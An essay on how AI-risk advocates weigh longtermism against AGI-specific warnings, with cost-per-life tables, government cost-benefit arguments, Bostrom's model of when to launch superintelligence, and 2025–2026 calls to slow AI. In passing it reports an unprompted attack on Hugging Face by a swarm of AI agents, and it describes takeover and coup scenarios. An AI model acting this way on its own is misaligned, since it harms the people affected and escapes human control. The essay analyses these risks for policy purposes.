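A commenter replying to MacAskill under Alexander's post argued that persuading people of longtermism before making the case about AI adds an unnecessary step. People have to believe the arguments about AI to work on AI risk, and longtermism doesn't make those arguments any easier to believe. Once people do believe them, longtermism hardly affects their decision.

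Arguing from AGI alone seems right for recruiting people to AI work, but it leaves advocates with no other argument if they lose the one about how likely a catastrophe is, which sceptics may well consider an improvement.

### One chance in a million

Alexander also claimed that caring about the far future rarely changes what people should do, though he could think of cases where it would. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth, and suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth 100 million lives. A person who counts only those ten billion should be indifferent, while a longtermist should prefer to prevent the war. He admitted that he had picked the numbers to get this result, and said that nobody ever gets the option of ending poverty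 for a billion people with certainty.

His more realistic example was a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. With seven billion people alive, that chance is worth 7,000 lives. Charities like those GiveWell recommends could save 7,000 lives for about $30 million, so a donor who cares only about people now alive should be willing to pay up to $30 million for that chance.

The result then depends on how much $30 million reduces the risk. The last column in this table uses 10¹⁴, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for the number of future people.

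| Cut in extinction risk for $30 million | Present lives saved | Cost per present life | Cost per life if 10¹⁴ future people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 | $430 | 3 cents |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,000 | $4,300 | 30 cents |
| 1 in 10 million | 700 | $43,000 | $3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 70 | $430,000 | $30 |

A longtermist would fund any of these. A donor who counts only people alive today should fund the top row, could reasonably choose either the second row or bednets, and should choose bednets over the bottom two. Alexander's claim that the two kinds of donor rarely disagree is therefore true only if safety work belongs near the top of the table.

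Alexander thought it did. He wrote that anyone with $30 million could probably cut the risk by much more than one in a million, and that nobody can reliably calculate such small numbers anyway. Lifland disputed both claims. At the same price, cutting the risk by one in 10,000 would cost $3 billion. Some effective altruists had recently discussed a fund that would try to achieve this for between $100 million and $1 billion. Alexander's break-even price was therefore only three times the most that ambitious donors hoped to pay, a difference well within the error of such estimates. Lifland also pointed out that some actions must have effects that small or smaller, such as one day of work by an average AI safety researcher.

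At Alexander's price, spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 30,000. If the chance is 10%, the money must remove one part in 3,000 of the risk, which doesn't sound hard. If the chance is 1%, that rises to one part in 300. At 0.1%, it is one part in 30, and it is hard to be confident that any research programme would achieve that.

This calculation also explains why most of these writers appealed to concern for other people as well as to fear. A researcher whose career's work lowers the risk by one in a million saves 7,000 people in expectation, but the researcher's own chance of survival improves by only one in a million. A purely selfish person therefore has very little reason to spend a career on the problem, though they have good reason to want governments to deal with it.

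### Lifland's estimate

Lifland suspected it was too convenient to conclude that people should work on AI whether or not they care about future generations. People may have accepted that conclusion without checking it, so he calculated what it would cost to save a life through different kinds of work if only people now alive count.

For AI, he started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would have to last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and that the 1% was a share of the risk, not a percentage point. He used Ord's 10% for the risk itself. One per cent of 10% of eight billion people is eight million lives, so saving each life costs $375.

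His other figures were $450 for animal welfare (converted into human lives), $1,000 for preventing engineered pandemics, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health. He concluded that work on existential risk is "approximately" as cost-effective as the alternatives, and that strongly preferring it may therefore require caring about future people.

Lifland explained in a footnote that "approximately" meant within one or two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10 or 100. On his central figures, AI work saves twelve times as many people per dollar as global health. Most donors would not call that approximately equal, but he did because he trusted the inputs so little. The comparison with animal welfare is close, but it depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and several readers thought he gave chickens far too little weight.

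Readers found weaknesses on the AI side too. One argued that the first billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk might achieve a lot, but that tens of billions would probably follow over the next few decades, and a new donor's money would then do 10 to 100 times less. If it does ten times less, the $375 becomes $3,750 and the advantage over global health nearly disappears. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than Lifland had assumed, so people might have to value future generations for the work to beat bednets. But he thought the best pitch often leaves out the philosophy, and he suggested telling people that humans will probably stop being the dominant species this century.

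Such calculations can differ widely. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century from all causes, and that spending $1 billion every year would cut that risk by a hundredth. His model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. He concluded that reducing existential risk was probably not the best use of money for someone who counts only benefits to people now alive, though it compared well with what rich countries pay for extra health care.

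Converting these estimates to the same units makes them easier to compare:

| Inputs | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of removing 1% of that chance | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, all extinction risks | 1% | $100 billion | about $130,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | 0.1% | $1 billion | $12,500 |
| Lifland, AI | 10% | $3 billion | $375 |
| Lifland's figure for global health | | | $4,500 |

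(The first figure leaves out the ranges of uncertainty in Lewis's model.) The top and bottom AI-related figures differ by a factor of about 350, although the calculations count the same people. The whole difference comes from assumptions about how likely the catastrophe is and how cheaply somebody can reduce that likelihood. Nobody has good evidence about the cost. Nanda gave a minimum figure for the danger but, as Lifland noted, hardly any argument about how a career or a donation would affect it, so his case for choosing AI over other causes is incomplete.

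Two corrections make AI work look slightly worse relative to bednets. Bednets mostly save small children, who have perhaps twice as many years ahead of them as the average person. And if the catastrophe comes late in the century, many people alive now will already have died of other causes. This second correction matters less the sooner AI becomes dangerous. Short forecasts therefore help the AGI-specific case both by making the risk more vivid and by implying that it threatens more of the people alive now.

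Alexander replied that he wasn't sure what anyone could learn from such numbers, because ordinary people asked to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't answer by calculating. He said his own longtermism rested on a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland thought this was a perfectly good reason and that advocates should say it. If they care about extinction partly because of the future that would be lost, he thought, it is a little dishonest to recruit people into careers without mentioning that. Like Alexander, he wanted advocates to bring up the danger before longtermism, but the two disagreed about whether the pitch should stop there.

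### The government's price for a life

Even without counting future generations, the case for AI safety is much stronger for governments than for donors, because donors compare it with the cheapest way of saving a life anywhere in the world and governments don't.

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance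 of dying in a car accident.

They listed measures that the US government could take and estimated that all of them together would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and valued the result as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
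2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, which makes the benefit at least $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and those years are worth $517 billion. The package therefore pays for itself without counting benefits to foreigners or people born later. Shulman and Thornley believed the reduction in risk was closer to 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

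The 0.1-point estimate is the weak part of the argument. To support it, they asked readers to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They called that a low bar, and perhaps it is, but with their cautious figures the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. A reader who thinks the effect is half as large as they assumed should therefore reject it.

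AI is also a small part of the plan. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised would go on protection against pandemics, and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. The AI spending would be worth it on its own if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. If AI causes a 1% risk per decade, which is close to Ord's estimate, the spending would have to remove one part in 650 of that risk.

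Lifland's doubts are compatible with this argument because the two tests set very different limits on what to spend per life saved. The $400 billion package would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. A donor who can save someone for $4,500 should therefore reject it, but a department that routinely spends millions of dollars to save one American on the roads should accept it.

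Shulman and Thornley thought concern for future generations was a bad basis for public policy. If the loss of those generations would be an overwhelming moral disaster, governments should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny cut in the risk. They might pay scientists to do something else, or train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to afford it. Voters would remove such a government. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't require such sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley expected it to achieve nearly as much, since the cheapest measures provide most of the benefit. It wouldn't justify refuges that could restart civilisation but would save few people now alive. They suggested that longtermists try to persuade the public to pay for those voluntarily. At $5 per American, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

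They warned that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people now alive of new medicines and longer lives. They listed this among the unacceptable sacrifices, which is awkward for some advocates. Their calculation supports spending money on research and monitoring. They didn't attempt the separate calculation needed for a long halt to AI development, which would have to include whatever people would lose by waiting.

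### The moral premises of recent appeals

The best-known book to call for a halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and can't choose what those systems will end up wanting. In their view, a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would want things that leave no room for people, and people would lose a fight against it. They therefore want governments to agree to stop anyone from building one.

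The argument's only moral premise is that everyone's death would be terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to argue that a small chance of a huge loss deserves attention, because they don't think the chance is small. Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that people now alive might prefer faster development because a good superintelligence could extend their lives, but they lose almost nothing by waiting if the machine is almost certain to kill them. A reader who puts the chance at 10% can't rely on this reasoning and still has to weigh the danger against the benefits.

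In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry, who presumably hold different views on population ethics. Extinction comes last in its list of concerns, which also includes the loss of jobs, freedoms and dignity. The demand for public support also rests on a moral premise, that nobody should impose such a change on people without their consent. Most citizens of a democracy already accept this premise, and it would still apply if superintelligence turned out to be fairly safe.

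The next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of leading AI developers. The July statement had 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. By early August it had more than 1,300, according to *STATEMENT* (2026), which the office of New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer issued in support. In a September *New York Times* report, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz described the employees' statement as a call for the industry to slow down and compared it to Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

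The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. Shivam explained in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they were not calling for a pause. The signers wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Their statement contains no reference to extinction or future generations, though some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

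Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had signed the statement, did call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), his two main reasons were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

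Those are familiar kinds of harm. In the passages that AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes, Amodei also sees harm in delay. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports him adding that the benefits will come only if people build the technology in the right way. He is weighing the dangers of speed against those of delay, a comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid by being nearly certain. The comparison requires no unusual ethics, but it depends on a judgement about how much safety each month of delay would add, and Amodei made that judgement as the head of a company that profits from AI.

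Employees spoke more bluntly about the risk of death. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week and had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning resembles the message Zabel had drafted four years earlier, about a small group of people being reckless with technology. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

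At such odds, hardly anyone needs a theory about the far future. Sanger and Volz reached for a more familiar comparison, Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 2001, which held that the government must act on even a remote chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon. One per cent is also Nanda's threshold. (The doctrine isn't an entirely happy precedent, since governments can do a lot of harm while acting on remote chances.)

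Alexander had predicted that leaving out the philosophy would turn the debate to whether the danger is real. The replies in September 2026 only partly support his prediction. President Trump addressed the danger briefly, saying that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction and calling the warnings a hoax. Most of the other objections concerned China or the motives of the people giving the warning. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing into regulation would mean losing the race to China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's posts a coordinated media operation, and *National Review* suspected that the leading companies wanted the government to protect them from competitors. None of these critics objected to arguments about the far future, such as the year 30,000, but few of them discussed whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence.

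## The case for keeping the wider ethics

MacAskill replied to Alexander later in 2022, in the comments on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, while the first reviews of his book *What We Owe the Future* were coming in. He didn't want anyone to stop talking about existential risk. He thought advocates should try several messages on different audiences, because people who have spent years with an idea are bad at guessing how it sounds to a stranger. But he leaned towards promoting longtermism, mainly because he was nervous about any plan to promote something other than what its supporters fundamentally care about.

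### Goals and means

For a longtermist, preventing extinction is largely a means to a good future. MacAskill worries about promoting a means because the facts that support it can change. A war might break out, somebody might invent a new technology, or better evidence might appear about when transformative AI will arrive. People who share the goal can then switch to another means, but people who have learned only the original means have no reason to.

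He gave two examples from other movements. Campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to replace beef with chicken, which probably means more animals on factory farms because a chicken is so much smaller than a cow. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to one of the best clean technologies.

Someone else in the movement made a similar point using effective altruism's own history. In the early 2010s, most of its members cared mainly about global health. If they had stopped explaining their principles and told newcomers only that some charities are extremely effective, which is true and easy to accept, they might have raised more money for bednets. But the movement might have taken much longer to ask whether anything mattered more than bednets, and so to take up AI.

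MacAskill also advised people to promote the ideas they are least likely to abandon within ten years, preferably ones that don't depend on a chain of speculative premises. For him, that meant the weaker form of longtermism. He acknowledged that others might be surer that transformative AI is a very big deal than that longtermism is true. He would presumably advise them to talk about AI, so this part of his argument supports promoting longtermism only for people who share his confidence in it.

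MacAskill followed the same advice in *What We Owe the Future*, promoting the weaker claim and giving AI takeover only a small part of the book. Yet he told Alexander that he, like most people working on existential risk, thought the large majority of that risk came from AI. A book about the goal should hold up better than a book about AI if the forecasts changed. The drawback was that readers could finish the book without realising how much of the danger MacAskill attributed to AI.

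### Dangers that leave people alive

MacAskill warned of three things that could go wrong if advocates relied on the threat of death. One was that they would neglect other ways to lose a good future. For example, researchers might solve the alignment problem, and whoever controls the resulting AI might use it to make bad values permanent. Everyone now alive might survive this comfortably, but MacAskill thought a large share of the future's expected value is lost in this way.

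Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers some of these cases. But Alexander's pitch was that you and everyone you know might die, and a listener who joins because of that has no obvious reason to stay once nobody is about to die. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, takes up the related question of whether strong longtermists should work only on existential risk, as Bostrom suggested in "Astronomical Waste". Strong longtermism doesn't require that if people can also make a surviving civilisation much better or worse.

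Another reader of Alexander's post added a practical difference, which is that longtermists want to reduce existential risk permanently, while someone worried about their own lifetime only needs it to stay low for that long. If civilisation survived this century but died in the next, nearly everything longtermists care about would still be lost.

Another warning was that if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear would drift away, and those who had frightened them would get a bad reputation. Longtermists would have reason to stay, because even a small remaining risk would matter to them. This prediction remains untested, because AI has advanced faster since 2022 than most people expected.

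### What a year's delay costs

MacAskill also warned that telling people how important AI will be would make some of those who don't care about future generations want it sooner. They would realise that a safe superintelligence might keep them alive and blissfully happy for a very long time, and would think the danger small by comparison. He said this accelerationist view was already common in Silicon Valley.

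Whether they would be right depends on how the number of people who die during a delay compares with the number of lives that extra safety would save, a trade-off Bostrom raised in 2014. The world's death rate in 2025 was 7.67 per thousand, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*, so if a safe superintelligence would end nearly all death, about 0.77% of the people it might have saved would die during a one-year delay.

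If the chance of catastrophe today is 10%, launching now saves 90% of people in expectation. After a year's wait only 99.23% of them are left, so the chance of catastrophe has to fall to about 9.3% to save as many. The delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. The required cut depends on how dangerous the launch is:

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Cut that justifies a year's delay | Cut as a share of the risk |
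|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 points | 77% |
| 10% | 0.70 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.39 points | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.09% |

The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay shrinks as the danger grows, because people who die during the wait were less likely to be saved anyway. At a 90% risk, almost any progress on safety justifies waiting, while at 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove most of the danger.

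Someone who counts future generations would accept a year's delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. Bostrom (2003) values a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at 10 million years of delay, so a reduction of about one part in a billion would justify waiting a year. That is about one seven-millionth of the 0.7 points above.

This answer assumes that later years count as much as earlier ones. If a planner discounts the future by 1% a year, delaying a long and wonderful future by one year loses about 1% of its value. The planner should want each year of delay to reduce the risk by about one percentage point, which is slightly more than selfish people alive today would ask for. So the longtermist's patience depends on both counting the unborn and not discounting the future.

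The LessWrong post *guys i might be an e acc* is close to a real case of what MacAskill feared. (An "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, wants technology to advance as fast as possible.) The writer had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and mostly agreed with it, but then wondered how much they supported a pause. The writer guessed that a ten-year pause would halve the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. With eight billion people alive and 60 million dying each year, the pause would save 400 million people from AI in expectation, but 600 million would die during it. The pause would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point a year, which is below the threshold.

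Selfishness can also undo safety work. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), even humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that makes AI somewhat safer could persuade these people to launch it much earlier.

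### Bostrom's risky operation

By 2014 Bostrom thought that people with a person-affecting view should probably prefer speed to extra safety. He modelled the question in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and he objects to writers who compare it to Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die each day.

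In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If they launch it and it goes well, they have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and live about another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That limit would be 33% if a successful superintelligence improved medicine enough to add only 20 years.

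Bostrom adds in a footnote that the probability can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would then justify killing just under 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Few people would accept that bargain, for reasons that a count of life-years leaves out.

Most of the paper is about how long to wait when waiting makes AI safer. This table gives his best delays if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

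| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life afterwards is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Both, with moderate aversion to risk | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

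Discounting future years lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth less than twice as much as a 40-year one. In the choice between now and never, Bostrom's formula then gives a limit on acceptable risk of about 44% instead of 97%. A better life afterwards raises the value again and shortens the wait. If life would improve enough, discounting also shortens the wait, because an impatient person doesn't want to put off the improvement.

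Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, more than three times the real rate of 0.77%. Most deaths will actually come later, when today's young people are old. If I put the real rate into his basic formula, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about eleven years.

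(The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people alive today would age during the wait and their death rate would rise.) At a 5% risk, the formula still gives no delay.

Bostrom also separates the time before anyone has AGI from the time between having it and deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the first AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get help from it. The best plan in many of his scenarios is therefore to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people became confident that ordinary medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live that long.

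People would also disagree about the launch date. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. This is a problem for advocates who say that delay is plainly good for everyone alive.

He says none of this settles what governments should do, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less careful countries, armies might take over the work, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, later warnings will also carry less weight. That is close to MacAskill's fear about lost credibility, though it could happen even if AI progress doesn't slow.

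In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and wanted to find out what it implies. He had planned to do the same analysis for the impersonal view but left it for later work, which he said might never get done.

One critic there predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as a case for acceleration, despite its caveats. Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). He wrote in the heading that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it", though he mentioned in the line below that slowing down at the very end might make sense.

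### A longer list of causes

By 2025 MacAskill was defending something broader than longtermism. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), an October essay that began as a memo for the movement's leaders, he wrote that he kept meeting people, many of them in AI safety, who thought effective altruism had done its job by pointing them to AI and could now fade away. He also kept meeting people who wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that the movement help make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well while continuing its older work.

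That would mean taking up several problems that AI safety researchers mostly leave alone:

- **AI welfare.** AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and somebody has to work out how to treat them and what rights they should have.
- **AI character.** Developers have to decide how an AI should behave in countless situations, and whether it should simply follow instructions or have a virtuous character of its own.
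- **Concentration of power.** A small group of people could use AI that obeys them to stage a coup.

He also listed AI-driven persuasion and the governance of space, among others. He wanted perhaps 15% of the movement's people to work mainly on such problems for now, rising to 30% or more. He also wanted about half of the movement's public debate online to be about the transition. He thought one more person in these areas would generally do more good than one more in technical safety. Fellowships were already training many safety researchers, and some employers paid them around a million dollars a year including shares, but almost nobody was training people to prevent an AI-assisted coup.

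A warning about extinction doesn't easily cover the three problems, because none of them has to kill anyone. But a person who cares only about people now alive has good reason to fear a coup, so the AGI-specific case can include coups fairly easily. AI welfare is harder to include, because people would have to care about a new kind of being.

Most of MacAskill's critics in the comments thought an AI takeover was more likely than he did. One argued that superintelligence will almost necessarily take control from humans, for good or ill, so most items on the list matter only if they help make it friendly. On this view, once it had control, democracy and AI character would hardly be separate problems.

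Toby Ord answered this with an example. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 90% chance that people waste most of the future even if it doesn't. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to about 30% and is probably easier. MacAskill agreed, but noted that this holds only if the second danger is large. If people who avoided a takeover would lose only half the future's value, then completely preventing takeover raises the expected value from 5% to 50%, while halving both dangers raises it only to 41%.

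Ord's example also depends on ethics. Wasting the future is as big a disaster as a takeover only for someone who cares about people who aren't born yet. Someone with a strictly person-affecting view would put much more of their effort into preventing the takeover.

Wei Dai, who once worked in cryptography research, had a different objection. He doubted that anyone could solve problems like AI welfare without a pause of several decades, because they depend on hard philosophical questions such as what consciousness is. He also thought that a movement of people whose jobs depended on having promising approaches might become overconfident and make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill replied that he favoured slowing down too, but that the first months of a slowdown are the most valuable. He thought that extending a slowdown from six months to a year would help at least as much as extending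 it from one decade to two, and would be far easier to achieve.

### Who still compares causes?

Other members of the movement complain less that particular problems are neglected than that the movement is losing the habit of looking for them. Effective altruists originally chose AI by comparing it with malaria, factory farming and other problems, and these critics say many now regard that comparison as finished. MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective-altruist groups at universities, and 80,000 Hours now focuses mainly on AI.

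One member described the result in a lightly fictionalised account of a retreat held by a local group that had dropped "effective altruism" from its name. Of about 25 people, only three or four were vegetarian or vegan, where the writer would once have expected about 70%. People nodded politely at a short talk on taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and a few seemed mildly offended. Hardly anyone asked the old question of where the money would do the most good. Because the account is fictionalised, it isn't evidence of how common the change is, but it illustrates the complaint.

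The writer's main worry was that a means can replace the goal. An organisation might play down extinction to gain allies and influence, intending to use them later to reduce the risk. But if it hires people who join for other reasons and rewards work that looks respectable, it may later find that few of its staff still care about the original problem. "AI safety" also covers many problems, including privacy, copyright and petty fraud, and someone who has never compared causes may not see why some of this work matters far more than the rest.

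The same writer recommended that AI researchers regularly compare their projects with factory farming, arguing that the suffering there is certain and horrible, so anyone who thinks a paper on AI regulation matters more should be able to explain how. A commenter on MacAskill's essay complained similarly about research within the field, saying that people compare causes once, choose AI safety and then stop comparing, and that companies keep funding a lot of research into the inner workings of models despite serious doubts about whether it reduces the risk.

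Claire Zabel, whose 2022 memo had recommended less emphasis on effective altruism in recruiting, agreed with MacAskill that the shift away from it had since gone too far. But she thought most of the movement's intellectual core still held its values and worked on AI because of them. In her view, they had only stopped believing that talking about effective altruism was the best way to act on them. If she is right, the values are being lost mainly among newcomers, who see older members working on AI but don't hear why.

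### Replies from the AGI-specific side

Defenders of the simpler argument can start by rejecting MacAskill's distinction. Most people value staying alive, and keeping their children alive, as ends in themselves. An advocate who warns them about AI appeals to something they fundamentally care about, even if the advocate also cares about the distant future.

A commenter replying to MacAskill in 2022 wanted AI risk to be "a broad tent where people who don't buy longtermism feel welcome". People who agree about the danger may decide the work isn't for them if they hear it framed as a duty to 10³⁰ future people. The same commenter doubted that spreading longtermist values would achieve much if transformative AI was less than 20 years away, because the values would have so little time to take effect. This is a strong objection to MacAskill's argument about slow changes in values, but a weaker one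 to the argument about AI locking in bad values, which could happen just as soon as an AI takeover.

The warning about accelerationists assumes that listeners care only about how long and how well people now alive will live. But as a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out, most people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for family can also be a reason to hurry, as it is for people with elderly parents. The wish for humanity to continue gives no similar reason to hurry, and Bostrom agreed that it belonged in the impersonal analysis he hadn't done. Even people who hold this wish only mildly should accept a longer delay than they otherwise would, and they don't have to be longtermists to hold it.

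The arithmetic may favour delay even on the person-affecting view. In one online exchange, a supporter of a pause guessed that stopping for a year around the arrival of AGI would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, more than ten times the 0.7 points that view requires. His opponent put the whole risk at not much above 10%, so he couldn't believe the benefit was that large, but he found it plausible that a pause would meet the 0.7-point threshold. Since they agreed on the threshold, their disagreement was about AI, which is what Alexander had hoped a simpler argument would achieve.

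Advocates can also ask for money instead of time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is over 5% of GDP annually. This is the most it could be worth spending to remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. But accelerationists have much less reason to oppose research that doesn't slow AI down, because nobody dies waiting for AI as a result. An earlier paper by Jones, which Bostrom cites, also partly supports the accelerationists, since it argues that people should tolerate a much higher risk from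 AI if it greatly reduces mortality.

Longtermism can justify gambles too. Another commenter on Alexander's post imagined a choice between five billion safe years on Earth and a bet with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a glorious future across the galaxies. A total utilitarian who simply multiplies value by probability should take the bet, but hardly anyone who wants to protect the people now alive would. So although teaching people to count future generations protects against one kind of recklessness about AI, it may encourage another.

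MacAskill himself has partly moved towards the opposing view. In 2022 he said that the agreement between people who prioritise the far future and people who don't was fragile. In 2025 he wrote that, with such large changes coming so quickly, longtermism is "not all that cruxy" for someone with an ordinary amount of concern for future generations. He still wanted effective altruists to remain willing to ask, every few years, whether they were working on the right thing.

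## Why the emphasis changed in the 2020s

Advocates may have stopped leading with future generations because AGI came to seem near, which let them warn people that their own lives were at risk. Or they may have left out effective altruism's ethics to distance themselves from the movement as its reputation worsened. The two explanations are hard to separate, partly because the most important event for each happened in November 2022. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was effective altruism's best-known donor, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

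### Shorter forecasts

The forecast that Alexander quoted in April 2022, with even odds of transformative AI by 2052, came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She started from how much computation the human brain does, estimated what it would take to train a neural network on that scale, and asked when somebody could afford to do it.

Cotra's forecast was one of the shorter ones of its kind. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared it with several other models. One model, based mainly on how long people had already been trying, gave even odds after 2100, and a weighted average of the models gave even odds by 2089. Forecasts based on judgement were closer to Cotra's, with dates between 2039 and 2059. So in 2022 an advocate could credibly say that AI might kill adults alive at the time, although forecasters disagreed about the timing.

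By the middle of that year, Cotra had shortened her own forecast. She now gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2040 and a 15% chance by 2030, up from 8% in her report's model. Her main reason was that her earlier definition had required too much of AI. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science, but she now thought it would be enough for AI to take over most of AI research, because it could then develop the remaining abilities quickly. She described her changes of mind as gradual. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so much of the change came from reconsidering the question rather than from reacting to one startling product.

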